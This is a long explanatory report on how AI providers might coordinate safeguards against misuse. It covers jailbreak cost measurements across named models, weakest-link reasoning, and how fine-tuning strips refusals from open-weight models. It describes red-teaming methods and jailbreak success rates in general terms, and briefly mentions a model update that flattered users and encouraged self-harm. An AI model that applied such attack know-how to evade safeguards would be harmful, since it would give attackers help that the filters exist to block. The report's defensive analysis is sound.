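# Joint defence across language models: coordinating safety filters between providers

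## What safety filters do and what it means to coordinate them

A large language model is a program that writes text and computer code in reply to written requests. Providers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that let the public use their models through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests directly. The strongest models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, so providers build safeguards, meaning any measures that keep a model from helping with serious harm. Each provider builds safeguards for its own service, so a person refused by one provider can take the same request to another, or to a model that runs on a private computer.

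Joint defence is any arrangement in which two or more providers make their safeguards work together. Its potential benefits depend on what a single provider's safeguards already do and what they don't cover.

### One request at one provider

Suppose a user opens an account with a fictional provider, company A, and asks its model to write ransomware for use against a hospital. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Company A's safeguards broadly follow those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

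The first obstacle is the model itself. Developers train models on examples of refusal and reward them for declining dangerous requests, so company A's model will most likely refuse. This training is imperfect. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

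For that reason, providers add safety filters. A safety filter is a separate program, usually a trained classifier, that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. Because the filter is separate, it may still stop a prompt that the model fails to refuse. In biology, OpenAI trains its model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together.

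A fast classifier first checks only whether the user's message is about biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. Most messages are about neither and go through with little computation. The ransomware request is about cybersecurity, so the system escalates the conversation to a slower and more careful model. Other companies arrange the input check differently. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request that triggers Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier goes to a less capable model instead, and the user gets a notice.

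The check on the reply has more information than the check on the request, since a reply can be plainly dangerous even when the request was vague. OpenAI's slower model compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks it if it matches a high-risk part of the list. For some higher-risk uses, activation classifiers run even earlier, tracking patterns in the model's internal calculations while it composes an answer. If the patterns resemble those that precede harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check examines the content, then either resumes the answer or stops it for good.

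Refusals and filters work mostly on the current conversation. A user can spread a project over weeks in pieces that each look acceptable, and account monitoring exists to catch this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across conversations. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The provider can also tighten the other layers for a suspect account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, says that the company's model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from users whom the company judges to be higher risk. Account monitoring covers more of a user's activity than any other layer, but it may act only after the user has received something useful.

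Company A's last step is to ban the account. In a severe case it may also go to the police, which *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists among the common responses. That paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry non-profit through which several leading developers share safety information. A banned user can register again unless the provider verifies identities.

In OpenAI's account of biological and chemical risk, none of these layers has to be perfect. An attacker would probably need tailored help over many steps, so one answer that slips through matters less than the accumulated effect of refusals, blocks and bans. This argument is sensible, but it holds only if the attacker keeps returning to the same provider.

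### The same user at the next provider

After the ban, the user opens an account with company B. Company B has its own filters and account monitoring but no record of what happened at company A, so the user appears to be a new customer with a clean history. If company B's safeguards are as good as company A's, the user gains little by switching, but if they are weaker, the ban has only delayed the user. The user might also divide the work, taking the innocent-looking parts to one company and the rest to the other, so that neither has enough evidence to act on.

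OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar real case. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, running on local machines. This does not establish that another model wrote the plan, since people can plan smear campaigns unaided, and this one seems to have reached almost nobody. But if the user had not returned with the status report, OpenAI would have had a record of the refusal and no sign of what followed.

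OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company was increasingly finding hostile actors who appeared to use several models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), one group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research and refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. Axios also reported OpenAI's confirmation that an actor it had disrupted was the same one that Anthropic had flagged in a threat report. It is hard to establish how often actors use several models, because a company learns what its users do on other companies' models only when they inadvertently reveal it or another company shares information.

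### Five forms of joint defence

Providers can coordinate in at least five ways, which differ in how much each company has to give up.

Sharing known jailbreaks is the least demanding form of coordination. A company that finds a prompt that defeats its own safeguards, or a competitor's, passes it on so that the others can test and repair their models. This reveals a weakness, which is awkward, and dangerous if the details leak; the Frontier Model Forum warns that such sharing must not create "roadmaps for malicious actors". But the companies don't need to share customer data, and each still decides for itself what to block. Company B could have fixed the same weakness in advance if the ransomware user had beaten company A's safeguards with a jailbreak, but it would have learned nothing from this form of sharing if company A had simply refused the user.

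Companies can also share signals, which are pieces of information that point to misuse, such as a flagged account, an attack pattern, or a content fingerprint (a short code, computed from a file, that lets another company recognise a copy). A signal from company A would have let company B watch the new account closely from the first day or decline to open it. Sharing signals also carries greater risks, because exchanging information about customers can compromise their privacy, and one company's mistake can lead others to act against an innocent person.

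A third possibility is for companies to run the same filter software. Company B then needs to know nothing about the user, because the filter that stopped the request at company A also checks requests to company B's model. In exchange, each company gives up part of the design of its own defences. A filter that checks text can work with any model that takes in and produces text, but an activation classifier depends on the internals of one model, and OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model it serves. Companies that share software can still differ in strictness, since each can choose how suspicious a request must be before the filter blocks it.

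Rating failures on a common scale concerns what companies do after they discover that a safeguard has failed, and does nothing directly about the user at company B. Anthropic points out that software security has a widely used score for the severity of a vulnerability and that the AI industry has no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks, so developers cannot easily tell which findings are most urgent and governments cannot tell when to step in. A company that accepts a common scale gives up the sole say over how serious its own failures are. It is debatable whether this is a larger concession than adopting someone else's filter. The concession is very small if the scale carries no duties, but it grows once customers or governments begin to act on the scores.

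The most demanding form of coordination is a common minimum standard, meaning a set of safeguards or a level of resistance to attack that every provider of a capable model would have to meet. Each company gives up the freedom to launch with weaker safeguards, even where those would be cheaper or more popular, and in exchange gets some assurance that other providers will meet the standard too. A voluntary standard binds only the companies that choose to join. Anthropic has said that it will work towards one, and that rules should eventually become regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

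### Why a stricter filter blocks more legitimate work

If all the providers made their filters stricter, they would get more false positives, which are harmless requests or users that a filter or signal wrongly marks as dangerous.

A typical filter scores each request for how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a threshold the provider chooses. Choosing the threshold is hard because the scores of dangerous and harmless requests overlap, particularly in fields where attackers and defenders do the same things. For example, a security engineer scanning a company's code for flaws asks for the same help an intruder would. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. It says that context separates legitimate from harmful requests in the high-risk dual-use group: "who is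 doing the work, and under what authorization?" The text of a request often doesn't contain enough information to answer that question.

Suppose a provider receives a million cybersecurity requests in a day, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 90 of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everything else blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so more than 99 per cent of what it stops is legitimate. If the provider lowers the score at which the filter blocks a request, the filter might catch 98 attackers but wrongly block 5 per cent of harmless requests, or about 50,000. The provider then catches eight more attackers but interrupts people doing their jobs 40,000 more times. That may be justified if the eight include someone about to shut down a power grid, but it would be unreasonable for a filter that guards against petty fraud.

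Providers make this choice knowingly. Anthropic blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", to be surer of catching harmful ones, and it made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. OpenAI reports tests by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risk, that show the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also let through fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3 per cent compared with 99 per cent.

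The trade-off between the two kinds of error holds only for a given filter with given information. A better filter can reduce both, and so can better information about the user, which is why OpenAI runs separate access programmes in which vetted security researchers and life-science organisations get help that the general public does not. A signal from another provider is information about who is asking, so it could let a company be strict with a few accounts and relaxed with the rest. But if companies act on each other's warnings, a false positive that would once have cut someone off from one service could cut them off from all of them.

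### Models that no provider is serving

Filters, account monitoring and bans all depend on requests passing through a provider's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without the developer's filters. The developer then has no account to suspend and no log of what the user asked. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can rapidly undo it. A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers can still apply filters, like any other provider.

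### Nine cases

Nine cases, most of them from 2025 and 2026, bear on how much joint defence can achieve. Comparisons of safeguards across models suggest how much a user gains by switching models after a refusal, and open-weight models show where providers' filters do not reach. Developers have an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share jailbreaks and threats. They also exchange data on adversarial distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model, against that company's terms), where competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all users, after researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak and the US government had imposed export controls. The attempt to agree on a severity scale for jailbreaks is a separate case. Other industries that share warnings about content and customers offer a comparison.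 The remaining two cases are shared filter software, whose failures could affect every company that uses it, and proposals for minimum safeguards and customer checks at every provider.

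## How much safeguards differ between models, and why the weakest matters

In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and SpaceX's Grok 4.5. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated that breaking the weakest model's safeguards would cost an attacker less than a hundredth as much as breaking those of either of the two strongest.

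### How FAR.AI put a price on a jailbreak

Developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a new model with their previous one. Customers can then tell whether the model has improved, but not how it compares with a competitor's. FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks against all four models, using several hundred thousand prompts.

The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI tried 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on these requests. A program assembled 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester put together the other 500.

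Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested candidates first on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and then on all 72. A candidate advanced to the next stage only if it succeeded at least half the time. Automated graders judged whether each reply complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful information. A candidate that worked on more than three quarters of a domain's 72 requests counted as a universal jailbreak for the model being tested in that domain.

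FAR.AI measures a model's robustness by how much it costs in API charges to find one universal jailbreak. For the headline figures, Timm and colleagues divide the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search on Grok 4.5 found 63 at about $58 each, which implies a total of roughly $3,700.

If the search finds nothing, there are no successes to divide by, so FAR.AI gives a statistical lower bound instead. When 1,000 randomly chosen candidates all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 would succeed. An attacker would then have to try several hundred candidates, on average, to find one that works. FAR.AI estimates that this search would cost at least about $14,200.

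| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

Grok 4.5 was weakest in the cyber domain, where a universal jailbreak cost $24. The expert's candidates succeeded far more often than the random ones against both of the weaker models. For Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6 per cent of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 per cent and about 2 per cent. The prices in the table therefore apply to an attacker who makes little effort.

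*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, overstates one result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, but in the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The report's cost tables show no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, so the test found no weak model in the domain that worries many governments most.

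### How far to trust the prices

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed attacker. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it is reliable. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the price rises from $24 to $206 if the attacker screens candidates cheaply first, and to $954 if the attacker tests each one in full. The equivalent figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are $581 and about $6,200. The models rank in the same order under every method, but the gaps between them change a good deal, so I trust the ranking much more than any single price.

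The $14,200 figure is the point at which FAR.AI's test ran out, not a measure of the strength of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A larger test might have found a jailbreak or raised the bound. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more to run but can be particularly effective against well-defended models. The prices are all for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude the attacker's time and the risk that a provider notices and closes the account.

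Some of the failures may also be less serious than they appear. The graders checked whether a reply was specific and usable, but not whether it was accurate or would have helped anyone cause harm. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues reply that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable, for which they cite a 2026 study, and that it is unlikely to explain such a large gap between models.

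The graders also missed some successful jailbreaks. When FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 replies by hand, they found that the graders had missed 24 per cent of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33 per cent in biology. The misses evidently aren't spread evenly across requests, since FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. If they were, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67 per cent, below the bar for a universal jailbreak. A result of "none found" is still weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed only 11 per cent.

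FAR.AI tested the four models under nearly identical conditions. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before the other three and with a lower limit on reply length, though the limit may have cut off fewer than one reply in a thousand. It first screened the two strongest models at a medium level of reasoning and the two weakest at a high level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference, if anything, favoured the weaker models.

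### Whether the gap lasts

The companies whose models did well or badly had done the same with their previous models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biology weakness of Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, an academic comparison from early 2026, found a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 stayed safe in 82 per cent of cases under the worst attack, while Grok 4.1 Fast and the Chinese model Doubao 1.8 did far worse.

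FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. Davies gives some support for this in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website. Testers broke every system they tried, but the time they needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Differences in general capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so a company does not automatically get strong safeguards by building a more capable model.

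Investment can also change the order. F5 Labs' undated *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks the newer Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models. F5 Labs uses a different measure and belongs to a company that sells security products, so this is only a hint that Grok's safeguards have improved. Safeguards can also change without a change in the model's name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models from ten developers respond to the same biology prompts over time. Most scores barely moved between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent.

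More recent models also differ widely. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in safety tests, publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 per cent. Gray Swan also ran a public contest on 24 models that month, in which the success rate of attacks ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

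These gaps are smaller than the ones FAR.AI found, but the two measures are hard to compare because Gray Swan counts single successes, which are much easier to achieve than a jailbreak that works across a whole domain. Even well-defended models occasionally fail by Gray Swan's measure, so a model for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak may still answer some harmful requests.

A model that refused everything would come first in a ranking based on resistance alone. The Safety Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026, therefore scores models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, with more weight on refusing the harmful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index, which has five evaluations and covers 56 models. It includes only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias, where the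 right answer is a matter of judgement. The firm tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers, because a determined attacker could do the same.

### The weakest-link problem

Economists call a problem "weakest-link" when everyone's protection depends on the least protected member. In Jack Hirshleifer's standard example from 1983, each resident of a low-lying island builds one section of the sea wall. The height of the lowest section determines how much the whole island floods, so raising any other section achieves nothing.

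Suppose that several models are all capable enough for what an attacker wants, and that breaking them costs c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ. An attacker who knows these costs will choose the cheapest model, so the cost of getting help from any of them is

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

With FAR.AI's figures, C is $58, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $278 to break, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cost $14,200 each. If Anthropic and OpenAI both doubled the cost of breaking their models to $28,400, C would still be $58. If Grok 4.5 became as strong as the best two, C would rise about fivefold, to $278, because the attacker would turn to Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini 3.1 Pro then caught up as well, C would rise about another fiftyfold, to $14,200. Strengthening Gemini 3.1 Pro alone would leave C at $58.

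This calculation is illustrative and covers only four models. A capable enough open-weight model could set a lower minimum than any model in FAR.AI's test. The weakest model can also differ by domain. In biology, all four models were above $14,200, so switching between them would not have made FAR.AI's search cheaper.

The minimum rule affects how much companies invest. "System Reliability and Free Riding", a 2004 paper by the economist Hal Varian, studies people who share the benefits of a defence but each pay for their own effort. If protection depends on everyone's total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does the work and the others benefit without contributing. If protection depends on the lowest effort, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing person, who therefore sets the level for all.

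Applied strictly, Varian's model predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI would have let their safeguards fall to the level of their weakest competitor's. They did not, probably because customers, regulators and courts are likely to blame the company whose model helped with an attack. The risk of blame can lead some companies to build strong safeguards, but it gives a company with weak safeguards little reason to care that they undermine everyone else's.

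The minimum rule also gives strong providers a reason to help weak ones. Once Anthropic's safeguards are far above the minimum, improving them further protects the public less than the same work would at a company whose model costs $58 to break. Such help could take fairly little work, because FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Its proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards draws on those defences.

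### A second calculation, with success rates

An attacker who makes only a few attempts faces odds rather than a fixed price. Take Gray Swan's chemical-weapons rates, and suppose that someone makes one attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra and one on Gemini 4 Neon. If the two safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.014) × (1 − 0.057) ≈ 0.070, or 7.0 per cent.

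The safeguards may not fail independently, since companies train their models in similar ways. If every attack that beat GPT-6.2 Astra also beat Gemini 4 Neon, the chance of an attack beating at least one of them would be 5.7 per cent, the same as for Gemini 4 Neon alone. If no attack beat both, the chance would be 7.1 per cent, the sum of the two rates. In this example, the overlap matters much less than the weaker model's failure rate.

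The stronger model's safeguards affect the result here, unlike in the calculation with costs. If OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards perfect, the combined chance would fall from 7.0 to 5.7 per cent. If Google instead reduced Gemini 4 Neon's figure to Astra's 1.4 per cent, the combined chance would fall to about 2.8 per cent, assuming independence. Improving the weaker model to a level a competitor has already reached would therefore help more than perfecting the stronger one.

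This is again an illustration, because Gray Swan reports average rates for each model and did not test the pair together. A real attacker would also try each model more than once.

### Why the minimum can mislead

FAR.AI claims in the subtitle of its launch post that frontier AI "is only as safe as its weakest model". That conclusion depends on attackers trying several models after a refusal, which FAR.AI considers likely but did not measure. Some people will give up or use only the service they already pay for. Strong safeguards at a popular provider protect the public from those people, whatever the provider's competitors do.

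A model with weak safeguards matters only if it can do the attacker's task. Almost any current model can write a convincing phishing email, so for that task the weakest safeguard among a very large group of models matters. Far fewer models can find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-protected software. If only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been good enough for a particular attack, the $58 price of Grok 4.5 would have been irrelevant. This objection is strongest for the most dangerous tasks, but it weakens over time as more companies reach the capability that only the leaders had before. Davies also found that safeguards and capability were only loosely related, so a model with weak safeguards may still be capable. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their developers' flagship models when FAR.AI tested them.

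Attackers who don't know which model is weakest can try several, because failed attempts cost little at FAR.AI's prices. Someone who wasted $300 on each of the two strongest models before turning to Grok 4.5 would have lost $600, which is a small obstacle to a criminal group. Attackers can also use a public leaderboard to find the weakest model. FAR.AI tries to limit this harm by withholding details of the successful jailbreaks, and it gave the companies an unredacted report before publication. The benefit of publishing is that customers and governments can put pressure on companies with weak safeguards, and those companies can no longer say that nobody has measured the difference.

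The most serious objection is that repeated attempts can expose an attacker. FAR.AI itself describes a race between finding a vulnerable model and being noticed by security staff. At Gray Swan's rates, and if attempts were independent, an attacker making twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 25 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 69 per cent against Gemini 4 Neon. A provider that closed the account after five attempts would cut those chances to about 7 and 25 per cent. Account monitoring can therefore partly make up for weaknesses in a model's other safeguards, but neither FAR.AI's prices nor Gray Swan's rates reflect its effect.

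When an attacker switches providers after a few refusals, the new provider has no record of those refusals unless providers share signals. Without sharing, the attacker's risk of being caught therefore grows much more slowly than the number of attempts.

### Safe models in combination

Judging a group of models by its weakest member can also make the group look safer than it is. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can combine models to cause harm even when each model is safe on its own. Misusing a group of models may therefore be easier than breaking the safeguards of its weakest member. Tests that examine models one at a time, as FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's do, cannot detect this difference.

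A developer's safety tests can also go out of date when its own model hasn't changed, because a competitor's new release creates combinations of models that the tests could not have covered. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing each model alongside others for as long as it remains in use. No developer can do this thoroughly alone, because it doesn't control when its competitors release or change their models.

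## Open-weight models, which providers' filters do not reach

A provider's filters work only on requests that pass through the provider's servers, so they do not cover a downloaded open-weight model. The developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but the user decides whether to use it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such tools valuable to release but trivial for a user to disable.

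Further training can also remove an open-weight model's refusals, and someone only has to do this once. A skilled team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Casper and colleagues say that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

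A developer also cannot recall or repair a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Every user depended on OpenAI's own copy, so the change reached all of them. By contrast, users download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from the website Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in it, OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one.

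### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to match each open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

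Open-weight models appear to lag further behind closed models in cyber capabilities than in general capabilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on a cyber index built by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, the average gap since January 2026 was four months. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

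These estimates depend on which benchmarks are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed the frontier by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train on material that resembles the public questions, deliberately or not, so public benchmarks could make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

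### What defenders can do with the time

Suppose that a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and open models are six months behind. If every closed provider has excellent safeguards, most attackers cannot use that ability until July. After that, they can download an open model that has it, and the closed providers' filters do not apply. The open model becomes the weakest link. A joint defence between closed providers therefore delays most attackers, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do in that time.

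Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing and did not release the model to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post, reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months of the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind.

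Finding a vulnerability protects users only once the fix is on their machines. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the time between Mozilla publishing a Firefox fix and users receiving it. They gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes and asked it to work out how to attack browsers that did not have them yet. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, and a single attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A person could lose files and passwords to such an attack just by visiting a web page. The model used the published fixes to locate the flaws, so software companies may gain as much from delivering fixes faster as from finding more flaws.

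Defenders are fixing more vulnerabilities. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If he is right, a six-month lag gives defenders less than six months' advantage.

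### What the NCSC has seen

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers were using agentic frameworks, programs that let a model carry out a long series of actions without a person directing each one. Security testers had developed such programs to probe their clients' defences. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

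The NCSC did not think the attacks were novel, because the weaknesses were all familiar and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attackers gained speed, persistence and lower costs, since a program can search exhaustively and without a break for a forgotten password or an unprotected server. The frameworks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

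This is good evidence that open models already play a part in real attacks, but it doesn't show how large a part. The resellers offer access to hosted models, where filters and account monitoring can still work, and Martin does not say how many attackers used each route. Attacks on familiar weaknesses also may not need a near-frontier model. If so, attackers could have carried out many of them with older open models, and they would have been possible even if open models lagged further behind the frontier.

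### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model while building it. The developer can try to keep the model from learning something dangerous by removing certain documents from the training data. If this works, the model has no hidden knowledge of it for a user to recover.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One model learned from the full dataset and others from filtered versions. To filter the data, a program searched every document for terms related to biological threats. In one version, it removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8 per cent of the main dataset. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent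 as much computing as training.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not lower their scores in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been kept out of their training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, where a step is one small adjustment to the parameters. This was more than ten times the resistance of the best methods that developers apply after the main training. The researchers acknowledge that this is still not much in absolute terms, because the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors. Attackers may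 have most difficulty finding good material. The questions and documents used in the study cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The study tested small models on multiple-choice questions, which is very different from testing a frontier model's ability to help with laboratory work. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, which suggests that the details of the method matter.

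It is also unclear whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge of software flaws. Removing that knowledge could make a model worse at legitimate programming and security work. The best evidence for filtering therefore comes from biology, even though the NCSC's evidence of actual misuse concerns cyber attacks.

### Training that resists tampering

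Developers can also train a finished model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. One method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing when it processes harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues found that it complements data filtering, because it stops a model from using dangerous documents that a user supplies. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working after further training, even on harmless text. No defence in the study stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied dangerous documents.

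Claims about this kind of training need independent tests. According to *TamperBench* (2026), designers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best defences withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, 500 steps on a small model would take less than an hour. Research groups use different attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare, so *TamperBench* provides a common test. The paper applies it to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, using nine kinds of tampering.

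A common test should make weak defences easier to spot. But Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them so expensive or difficult that fewer people can do it.

### Checks before release

Because a release is irreversible, the developer must decide beforehand whether a model is too dangerous to publish. Ordinary safety tests are a poor guide because they measure a model with its safeguards intact. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers first retrain their own model for harmful purposes and then measure what it can do. They report that the difference in dangerous capability between the original and retrained models grows with model size, so this test matters most for the largest releases.

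Even a careful test can miss behaviour that a stronger attack would reveal, because the developer has to guess how much money and skill future attackers will have. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

Staged release gives a developer more time to find problems. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, give GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more people gained access, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Yet when Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, simple methods got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same methods did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

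Both companies have an interest in the matter, because Z.ai was describing its own model and Anthropic a competitor's, but their accounts are compatible. A developer can test a model thoroughly and still publish it with weak safeguards, so checks before release protect the public only if a bad result can stop or delay the release. The 64 to 100 per cent range matters less than it would for a hosted model. Strong refusals would have hindered people who run GLM-5.3 unmodified, but a determined group could have removed them.

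### Filters at companies that host open models

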